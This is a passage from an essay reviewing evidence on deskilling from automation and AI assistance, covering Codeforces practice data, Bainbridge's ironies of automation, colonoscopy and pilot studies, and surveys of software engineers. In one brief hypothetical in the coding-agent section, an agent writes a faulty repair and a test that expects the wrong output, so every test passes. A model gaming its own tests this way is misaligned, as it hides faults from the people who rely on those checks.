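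These contests measure only part of a programmer's skill. Contestants write short programs from scratch, whereas engineers also design large systems and maintain other people's code. An ICPC score also belongs to a team, so it only roughly measures any one member's skill.

### A proxy for AI-style practice

Codeforces records what people submit but not the tools they use. Yao therefore relied on three features of their practice: the share of problems they solved on the first attempt, the median number of attempts per solved problem, and the share of rapid retries, meaning new attempts within 30 minutes of a failed one.

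A programmer working alone might submit a program that is too slow, then one that fails on an empty list, and ten minutes later one that passes. An AI's program might have passed on the first attempt, but if it had failed, she might have taken longer to try again because she would have been debugging code she hadn't written. Yao combined the three features into one score with roughly equal weights. A higher score means more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts and fewer rapid retries.

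People can produce the same pattern without AI. They will often pass on the first submission if they pick easy problems, test their programs carefully beforehand, or first read another contestant's solution, since solutions become public after each contest.

Good programmers might also solve problems at the first attempt, but Yao's checks suggest that the score doesn't simply measure skill. Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt, apparently because they chose harder ones. Individuals solved more at the first attempt as they improved, but someone would have to gain about 1,350 rating points to match the shift Yao found among recent entrants. These checks don't address the choice of problems, and if anything they show that it affects the score.

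### A drift that doesn't match the release dates

Yao divided users into three cohorts by the date of their first rated contest: 2015 to 2018, 2019 to June 2021, and from GitHub Copilot's preview in late June 2021 to the end of 2024. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more in the newest cohort than in the oldest. The median number of attempts fell by about a third of an attempt more. Rapid retries fell by 1.9 points more when Yao adjusted for how much people practised, but without that adjustment they rose by 1.8 points relative to the oldest cohort.

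The timing of this drift doesn't support AI as the explanation. Neither of the two newer cohorts changed abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and a separate analysis of 1,712 established users found no shift towards AI-style practice then. The middle cohort was already diverging from the oldest one before the release. At the same stage of their careers, the middle and newest cohorts solved almost exactly the same share of problems at the first attempt, although the middle cohort had joined before either tool existed.

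The difficulty of the problems doesn't fit well with AI as the explanation either. The newest cohort had no advantage over the oldest on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most, and its largest advantage was on problems rated 2000 to 2399. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports simulated Codeforces ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1673 for its successor o1, and 2724 for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. So for most of the period, AI would usually have failed on the problems where the gap was largest.

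Models may have done better on old practice problems that were in their training data. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 did well on easy Codeforces problems from before its September 2021 training cut-off and much worse on later ones. But those were easy problems, so this probably doesn't explain the gap on hard ones. Yao accepts that changing habits and growing experience could explain the drift.

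### Smaller rating gains outside the finals

Yao then asked whether people with a more AI-like practice score improved less. This analysis covered 6,690 users who were still practising after ChatGPT's release. For each of them, Yao subtracted their average rating before the release from their average rating afterwards. The table shows how this gain differed between people whose practice scores were one standard deviation apart, after adjusting for their earlier rating. The brackets contain rough 95% confidence intervals:

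| First rated contest | Never in the ICPC or IOI finals | In the finals at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −6 points (−16 to 5) | −4 points (−21 to 13) |
| 2019–June 2021 | −16 points (−25 to −7) | 0 points (−15 to 15) |
| June 2021–2024 | −34 points (−51 to −17) | +20 points (−30 to 71) |
| All | −18 points (−25 to −11) | −4 points (−16 to 9) |

The 18-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Users gained about 300 points on average, and practice style explains well under 1% of the variation in gains among people who never reached the finals. Lichess' *Winning Probabilities in Chess* gives the standard formula for what a rating lead is worth:

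expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

In the chess rating system, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76 and a lead of 18 points gives 0.53, compared with 0.50 for equal players. Codeforces uses a modified version of that system, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A smaller gain doesn't mean that anyone lost skill, so the "erosion" Yao describes is a failure of skill formation, not atrophy. Ratings are also relative. If everyone improves equally, nobody's rating changes, and someone who learns as much as before can fall behind because her rivals are learning faster or cheating with AI. AtCoder judged AI's overall effect on its ratings "not significant at present" in an earlier notice, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement*, but this may not apply to Codeforces or to later years.

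The difficulty of the problems people chose may explain the result just as well as AI use does. Someone who practises on easy problems will solve most of them right away and improve slowly, with or without AI. Yao adjusted for earlier ratings and, in a further check, for the amount of practice, but not for problem difficulty.

The effect is larger in newer cohorts, which fits Yao's interpretation because the oldest cohort learned to compete before these tools existed. But newcomers' ratings usually have more room to change, so any bad practice habit would probably show up more clearly among them. Newcomers who reached the finals would be a useful comparison, but there were only 260 of them, and the interval for their result is very wide.

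In another analysis, Yao measured how much each person's practice style had changed instead of how AI-like it was after ChatGPT. Outside the finals, people who had moved towards AI-style practice gained no less than the others (p = 0.38), which also counts against the idea that this style slows learning. The two results are easier to reconcile if the practice score partly reflects lasting differences between people, such as how ambitious they are when choosing problems.

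The difference between finalists and non-finalists is also fragile. It is barely significant overall (p = 0.048) and shrinks to almost nothing under the least favourable assumptions about who stopped practising. It is no longer significant if the practice score excludes rapid retries (p = 0.45).

### Scores at the collegiate finals

Contestants at the ICPC finals couldn't have used AI to improve their results. Yao compared the number of problems each team solved with how far its members' practice had shifted since before ChatGPT, using 579 results from 444 contestants between 2023 and 2025.

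In the newest cohort, where people solved an average of 4.8 problems, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with solving about 0.12 more. This estimate comes from 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao puts more weight on the comparison with the oldest cohort, in which larger shifts were associated with slightly lower scores. The two associations differ by about 0.16 problems per standard deviation (p = 0.028).

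However, this p-value depends on debatable choices. Other reasonable ways of calculating the uncertainty give values from 0.04 to 0.18, and the p-value rises to 0.31 when Yao includes contestants who practised less. The IOI result is in the same direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The evidence that AI-style practice helps finalists is therefore weak, though it makes a large harm to the newest finalists less likely.

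Experience is another possible explanation. The newest finalists were near-beginners when Yao first measured their practice, so they may have become better both at solving problems on the first attempt and at winning contests. Experience probably isn't the main reason, because adjusting for it and for rating growth hardly changed the estimate.

### Replacing practice or supporting it

Yao explains the two results by distinguishing two ways of using AI. In the substitute mode, AI replaces practice, as when a student pastes in the problem and submits the answer. In the complement mode, AI supports practice, as when a student attempts the problem, asks why her method is too slow, and then writes a faster one herself. Both students' programs may be accepted at the first attempt, so the practice score can't distinguish them.

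Yao expresses this as a simple model in which unaided skill z depends on effort e and AI use a:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

The second part means that someone who makes no effort gains no skill, however much she uses AI. Yao also assumes that AI makes effort more productive, so a student who practises hard learns more with AI than without it. Anyone can enter an online contest, so Codeforces includes both students who practise hard with AI and those who let it replace their practice. A qualifying round without AI admits only people whose unaided skill is above some threshold, which should remove most of the second group. Most of the AI-style practice among those who qualify would then be the kind that builds skill.

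Evidence from chess gives some support to the idea that a powerful tool can help people practise. According to research by Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year on average, mainly among weaker players. But a chess computer typically gives feedback on moves while the player still has to play the game, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise.

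The distinction is plausible, and the experiments that Contractor and Reyes identified support it better than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use do. Yao's data add little because they don't show which mode anyone used. Yao didn't measure whether AI makes effort more productive, but assumed it in the model.

Selection could also produce much of the pattern without two modes. Suppose AI-style practice slowed everyone's learning by the same amount. Finalists who practised this way qualified despite it, so they probably had unusual talent, good coaching or strong teammates. Looking only at finalists would therefore make the harm seem smaller than it was, and could even make AI-style practice look beneficial if talent and teammates matter more in the finals than in the qualifying rounds. Yao argues that uniform harm would appear among finalists too, but the estimates for finalists aren't precise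 enough to rule out a reduced harm.

Even if Yao's interpretation is right, AI-free qualifying rounds may only identify people who would have practised properly anyway. Or students may practise harder because they know they will have to compete without AI, in which case the rounds also help to create skill. Yao can't tell which is happening. Yao expects medical board and bar exams to separate the two kinds of user as well, and suggests that candidates for these exams have stronger incentives to prepare for the test.

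### What a longer record can show

Shen and Tamkin tested hurried programmers minutes after they first used a library. Yao followed motivated people over several years and, for some of them, had results from demanding contests without AI. The difference Yao found, 18 rating points, is smaller than one might expect if AI-style practice did great harm over time. But the practice score may well be a poor measure of AI use, in which case a large effect of AI could still appear as a small difference.

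The sample could also leave out people whom AI harmed. Everyone Yao added from outside the finals rosters had reached a rating of at least 1400, so the data exclude beginners who gave up and people who relied on AI from the start and never became that good. The study is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects weaker students, for whom the risk may be greatest.

Records of which tools people used would solve the biggest problem. Yao also suggests studying places that introduce or abolish AI-free qualifying rounds, which could show whether these rounds change how people practise. Pan and colleagues propose checking online results against in-person ones to catch cheats. Testing the same people repeatedly in person, on problems of similar difficulty, could show whether their unaided skill was growing or declining.

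## The ironies of automation, from control rooms to coding agents

Other professions have worked with automation for much longer than programmers have, and researchers can often tell when people started using it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that people who supervise automatic systems still need the skills of manual control but lose the chance to practise them. Later studies of doctors, pilots and accountants partly support this, though none of them tested the same people before and after automation alongside a control group that went without it. The argument also applies to programmers who supervise coding agents, but they can usually take their time before stepping in, while plant operators often have to act quickly.

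### From operator to monitor

Bainbridge begins with the engineers who design control systems for industrial plants. They may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. But the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble when the plant is running. Designers also leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.

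The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last action. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

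Diagnosing the fault takes general knowledge of how the process behaves. This knowledge gets harder to recall the less people use it, and Bainbridge argues that they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. She expects operators taught theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. At manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. A programmer's general knowledge is part of her skill, and her understanding of the code corresponds to the operator's knowledge of the current state.

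Researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people perform worse because automation has reduced them to monitoring. Lost skill and inattention can both cause it, and it isn't always obvious which one did. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, mention a flight crew that relied on automated settings and didn't notice that the plane was 70 miles off course. They suggest that the crew may have lost skill. But the crew may just not have been paying attention, in which case more practice at manual flying wouldn't have helped much.

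Bainbridge considers monitoring partly impossible, although it looks like the easier of the two tasks. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

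The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it makes decisions faster and considers more factors than a person can, so the operator also can't check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to judge them.

Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have these skills. She gives this concern one sentence and no data. If the concern is right, the early years of automation are a poor guide to later ones, because the system works well while the people who learned by hand are still there. The paper argues from other people's research, so its individual steps have better support than its conclusion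 that automated plants are in danger.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Some of her remedies concern the design of the machine. Operators need alarms for rare events, but too many flashing red lights will confuse them. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can bring the plant back under control. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by a method and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

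How to handle a failure depends on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft can't shut down in the air, so its pilots need to practise responses until they are automatic, to give them time to think. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they shouldn't build the plant.

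She suggests preserving operators' skill by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by giving them practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation.

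An operator who follows a computer's advice also gets no practice at working things out. Bainbridge speculates that a very clear display might teach operators less about the plant, since people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. This fits later research on how easier practice can produce less learning.

Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

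### Endoscopists after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from modern AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

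At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used the system on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 doctors did in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.009).

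Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things changed over the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attributed the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check whether they had rushed. The drop was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but patients from a waiting list may differ in other ways.

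Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, fewer than they had found unaided before they had it. That difference could be due to chance, but an effective AI system should have raised the rate. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower it without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in those trials also used it on other days, which could have made them worse without it.

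Even if AI caused the drop, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than lack of practice. In the second period, the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than before. People with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget how to spot an adenoma after such a small reduction in practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and doctors may keep that habit when they work without it. Osmani similarly asks whether the doctors had lost skill or only changed their habits.

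Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when AI goes away altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In Norway, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

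| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. However, AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had been practicing for about a year and a half longer by the last phase, and normal learning could have hidden a loss. The results for the experienced group are compatible with a drop to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

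*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, who called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable AI may reasonably shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with AI off. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in every shift, but the Polish doctors were already working without AI on many days, and their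 detection rate still fell.

### Airline pilots without their instruments' help

Pilots have used automation for longer, and their work separates physical from mental skills more clearly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All 16 reported considerable early training in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two said they still practised this at least sometimes.

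Most of the pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with speed during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Still, their physical skill held up better than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

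The pilots did worse at the mental tasks that computers normally do for them than at flying by hand. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, though all said they had once practised it extensively. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet, whereas their altitude errors while flying by hand had averaged less than 1,000 feet. Errors this large suggest that the pilots had lost track of what to do next, since someone who merely handles the controls badly will usually notice much sooner. Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument failures, such as a false altimeter reading. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems recognising these failures than flying by hand.

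About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% with the autopilot and flight director off. Pilots whose minds wandered more while they used automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that people may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. This conclusion rests on a correlation among 16 pilots, and better pilots may also be more attentive.

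Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't measure how much skill they had lost. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, described by Casner and colleagues, supports the idea that they had forgotten something. Mengelkoch's team trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their physical skill, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Programming is almost entirely mental work, so these results are more worrying than reassuring for programmers.

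### Accountants and call-centre staff

Office workers can lose skill without anyone noticing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of an IT services firm that stopped using its software for fixed assets, the equipment and other property a company keeps for years. The software had automated the accounting and reporting for these assets, apparently well. Without it, the accountants' daily work suffered, and both they and the firm had to find ways to recover. The researchers argue that the accountants had lost skill while the software was running, but that the loss only became visible when it stopped.

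This is a case study of a single firm, with no test of the accountants' skills before the software arrived. Some of the disruption would have occurred anyway, because even an accountant with perfect knowledge needs time to replace a missing system. But the case shows why a company can't assume that its staff could manage without their tools just because work is running smoothly. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen adds that losing an obsolete skill is not a problem in itself and may be necessary to benefit from automation. It becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough to take over.

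Customer-support staff appear to have learned from an AI tool that suggested replies during conversations. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found that during outages, staff who had been using the tool still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. When using the tool, they still had to decide what to send, and they saw how each customer responded. So they kept practising the job, with good examples to learn from, unlike the operators Bainbridge described, who monitored automated systems. In this respect the tool was more like a chat assistant than a coding agent that does the whole task.

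### Supervising a coding agent

Shukla and colleagues applied the ironies to app and website designers, drawing on more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit discussions. Many designers expected AI to take over repetitive tasks and free them for more creative work. Some replied that checking its output cancelled out the time saved. Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, citing a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The designers' comments are opinions and don't show whether anyone lost skill, but the ironies apply to programming in much the same way.

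Suppose a programmer has an agent extend a program that collects temperatures from weather stations. The agent adds new stations and draws charts without trouble, but when some readings go missing, it fails several times to find out why. The programmer then takes over the hardest problem in the project, having done none of the easier work that would have taught her how the program stores its readings. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones.

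Automated tests serve as alarms here, warning the programmer when the program stops behaving as expected so that she doesn't have to watch it herself. But if the agent also writes the tests, somebody has to notice when a test is wrong. In the debugging example, the faulty repair made the program report 0 degrees for a station without readings. An agent that made this repair might also write a test that expects 0, and every test would then pass. Bainbridge advised that systems should fail obviously, which here means that the program should stop with an error instead of reporting 0.

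In one respect, a programmer is better placed to check the machine's work than a plant operator is. Bainbridge thought a person could not check a computer that applies fully specified rules faster and more accurately than any human. But a request to an agent is rarely fully specified, and the programmer usually has information about what she wanted that the agent lacks. She can judge whether the charts are useful even if she could not have produced them as quickly. Judging whether the underlying code is sound is harder, and later experiments have tested how well people do it.

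A programmer who uses coding agents may lose skill as the pilots did in navigation, since she too leaves most of the mental work to the machine. For now, agents probably still fail often enough to give her some practice, much as frequent alarms do for an operator. As agents improve, she will get less of this practice and, by Bainbridge's final irony, need more deliberate training. Some engineers already say that they are getting worse at programming, but their reports need the same scrutiny as the endoscopists' figures.

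Bainbridge's point about generations may matter most. Many engineers who now supervise agents learned to program before agents existed. A company might see them work well with agents for years and conclude that supervision is easy, when it depends on experience that its newest employees aren't getting. The accountants' case suggests that this gap could stay hidden for a long time. But the gap isn't inevitable. The children who learned Python with Codex and also had to change every program by hand did about as well without AI as those who had never had it.

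### Time to read and undo

The comparison with control rooms is weakest for sudden takeovers. A chemical process keeps changing while the operator tries to understand it, but code stays the same until somebody edits it. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo an agent's changes within minutes and investigate afterwards. Few have to take over in seconds, as a pilot might. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

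Losing track of the current state is much less serious for a programmer than for a control-room operator, because she can spend an hour reading before she changes anything, whereas the operator might have to act at once. In Martin-Lopez and colleagues' study, people who could reread their code did only slightly worse after working with AI.

When an online shop stops taking orders, every minute costs money, and the engineer on duty may never have read the code that failed. Going back to the previous version is often the best response, just as shutting down a plant is when that is simple and cheap. But it doesn't recall emails the program has already sent or restore customer records it has deleted. It may also be impossible if the fault is months old and other parts of the program now depend on the faulty code.

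Time pressure can also come from the amount of code. An agent can write in ten minutes what takes an engineer an afternoon to read carefully, and an employer who bought the agent to save time may set a deadline that doesn't allow her the afternoon.

Even unlimited time only partly makes up for missing general knowledge. A programmer who doesn't know that Python creates a default list only once can study `average_so_far` for an hour and still see nothing wrong with it. If she had a reason to suspect the list, she could look it up or ask an AI, and the gap in her knowledge would delay her by an hour or two instead of causing an accident. The danger is greater when she has no reason to suspect anything and approves the code.

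Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual control is also much easier to apply in programming. Power station operators need a simulator to practise handling rare faults safely, whereas a programmer can open the version of her program from before the agent's repair, try to find the fault herself, and then compare her solution with the agent's.

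## Skill loss among working software engineers

Bainbridge's argument implies that engineers who supervise coding agents will gradually lose the skills they need to take over from them. Some engineers say this is already happening to them, while others say they are learning faster. The surveys and interviews that record these views are reasonable evidence that engineers now get less practice writing code, but they can't show whether engineers have become worse at it, because nobody tested the participants without AI.

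### Less time writing code

In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants (*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 2026). The first questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents from 28 countries. The second had 101, of whom 95 had also completed the first. In the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using an assistant, and 2% said they spent more.

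The 82% figure compares working with AI to working without it, so it does not measure change between October and the following April. About 80% had already given the same answer in the first questionnaire. Among people who answered both times, the average rating for writing code fell from 2.10 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means much less time and 3 means about the same. This change was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

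The balance between creating and checking code changed more clearly. Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for designing, writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), then subtracted that average from the one for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points over the six months (p = 0.006). However, reviewing was the only task on which engineers reported spending more time than they would without AI, and the increase was slight. The extra reviewing therefore doesn't seem to have replaced much of the practice they lost.

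Vella and Blincoe suspect that some of the time went to work outside their six categories, namely directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They call this "supervisory engineering work". They drew the idea from participants' written comments and propose it as a category for further study.

Supervising an AI assistant is more active than watching dials in a control room, and the engineer decides which tasks to hand over. She probably keeps some of her skill at reading code. But people who practised either reading or writing LISP became fluent mainly in the one they had practised, so supervising may do much less to maintain her ability to write code.

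The survey was also conducted before agents did much of the work. In April 2025 the most popular tools were still GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, each used by 58% of respondents. Engineers who now have an agent build whole features presumably write even less code themselves.

### What Anthropic's engineers said

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code from February and August (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025).

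Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. The transcripts suggest they were also steering it less. Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input averaged 21 per transcript in August, up from 10 in February, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Still, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

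Engineers handed over more than routine typing. 55% used Claude daily for debugging, and 42% used it daily to explain existing code. Debugging and code reading are two of the abilities Shen and Tamkin consider most important for checking AI-written code.

Some of the people interviewed worried that their skills were atrophying, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Several of their examples describe something other than atrophy. One engineer described a loss of code understanding, pointing out that somebody who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and learns how the system works, which happens less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it and so doesn't develop the expertise, which is a failure to form a skill.

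Other comments describe atrophy. One engineer was "for sure atrophying" but believed the skills would come back if needed. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence that experienced engineers have forgotten how to program than that they learn less about new tools and systems.

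Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", similar to Bainbridge's irony, in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that may atrophy from overusing it. One engineer worried less about being unable to do tasks alone than about being unable to use AI safely for the tasks that mattered. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way that only someone with experience would have recognised.

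A senior engineer said they mainly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way". Earlier in their career, they said, they would have had to make a deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automation, that later generations of operators would lack the skills earlier ones had gained through manual work. To maintain their skills, some engineers occasionally do a task without Claude even when they know it would succeed.

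### Engineers who say they learn more

Others at the company were not worried. One said that AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. Many worked outside their own field. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces, and one said they could now work on parts of a system they would once have been scared to touch. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

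Engineers can do more kinds of work with AI without acquiring more skills. One of these engineers built a complex interface that impressed the designers, but told them that Claude had done it, and reported that they could not have built it alone. This is assisted performance, like that of the consultants whose AI "exoskeleton" left them with no lasting ability. But an engineer who repeatedly builds interfaces this way and has to fix what goes wrong might well learn something about them. The study can't distinguish this kind of learning from assisted performance alone.

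Engineers elsewhere give similarly mixed accounts. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants said AI had given them "a level up on understanding new concepts", while another complained that it "destroys" learning because you get a working solution without knowing why it works. In *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers and found that AI gave them more autonomy but made them anxious about losing skill.

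### Larger surveys of developers

The 2026 Stack Overflow survey had 30,903 respondents. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59% said they intentionally avoided AI at work or school, and 17% gave losing job skills as a reason. But TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that only 17.2% of developers use no AI tools, so most of the 59% must use AI for some things and avoid it for others.

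It is less clear what the 17% were afraid of. TechRadar gives the same percentage for developers concerned that AI may replace them, so they may have feared losing their jobs rather than their skills. If IT Brew is right that the 17% refers only to people who avoid AI, then about 10% of all respondents avoid it to protect their skills. The respondents also aren't a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, and they may be warier of AI than most because they regularly go to other programmers for answers.

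Surveys by two companies that sell to software teams seem to conflict. In Adaptavist's survey of 1,000 developers in five countries, 63% said AI had reduced how much they learned through hands-on coding, and 43% felt they had fewer opportunities to learn, according to ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*. In JetBrains' survey of 28,945 developers, 59% of regular AI users said they learned new technologies, frameworks or languages faster, according to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

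Developers' reports of learning languages with an assistant could be consistent with Shen and Tamkin's results, because developers may say they have learned a language once they can get things done in it with the assistant's help. Shen and Tamkin's AI users could get things done with the Python library Trio, but they learned less about it than participants who worked without AI.

Few developers rely on AI alone to learn. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a separate survey in which 1% of respondents did so, while 58% used AI together with technical documentation. Experienced developers still turned to the documentation first. Experiments that give people an assistant and a deadline may therefore exaggerate how much learning engineers lose when they set out to study.

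### How far to trust these reports

Engineers can probably say fairly reliably whether they write less code than they used to, and they are the best source on what worries them, but they are much worse at judging whether their skills have declined. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which AI made developers 19% slower, although the developers estimated that it had made them 20% faster. People who can't tell whether a tool recently saved them time are unlikely to notice a gradual decline in an ability they seldom use. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, identify such gaps between self-reports and independent measurements as a recurring pattern in productivity research.

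Engineers may also overestimate how much skill they have lost. An engineer who has used an agent for months and then spends a frustrating afternoon without it may conclude that she has forgotten how to program, when she only needs a few days to readjust.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents to give their names and to recall their use of AI a year earlier. About half of them joined in response to posts on the company's internal chat, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 people who replied. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, and that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. That second bias makes the admissions of lost skill somewhat more credible, since an employee trying to please the company would have little reason to invent them.

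Asking engineers how confident they feel doesn't solve the problem. In a conference talk, *The Specialisation Trap*, Vella (2026) described results that the paper with Blincoe had left out. The questionnaires included an eight-item scale of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at difficult things. Most engineers felt more capable when using AI, and the average score barely changed over six months. Their ratings of their ability relative to other people's fell slightly, perhaps because more of their colleagues had gotten the same tools.

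These answers describe how capable people feel with the assistant available, so someone could honestly report high confidence and still be unable to work well without it. Junior engineers were more likely to report high self-efficacy, but Vella suspects from their written comments that AI had made their work easier rather than given them mastery, and warns against mistaking "assisted capability" for the ability to do the work unaided.

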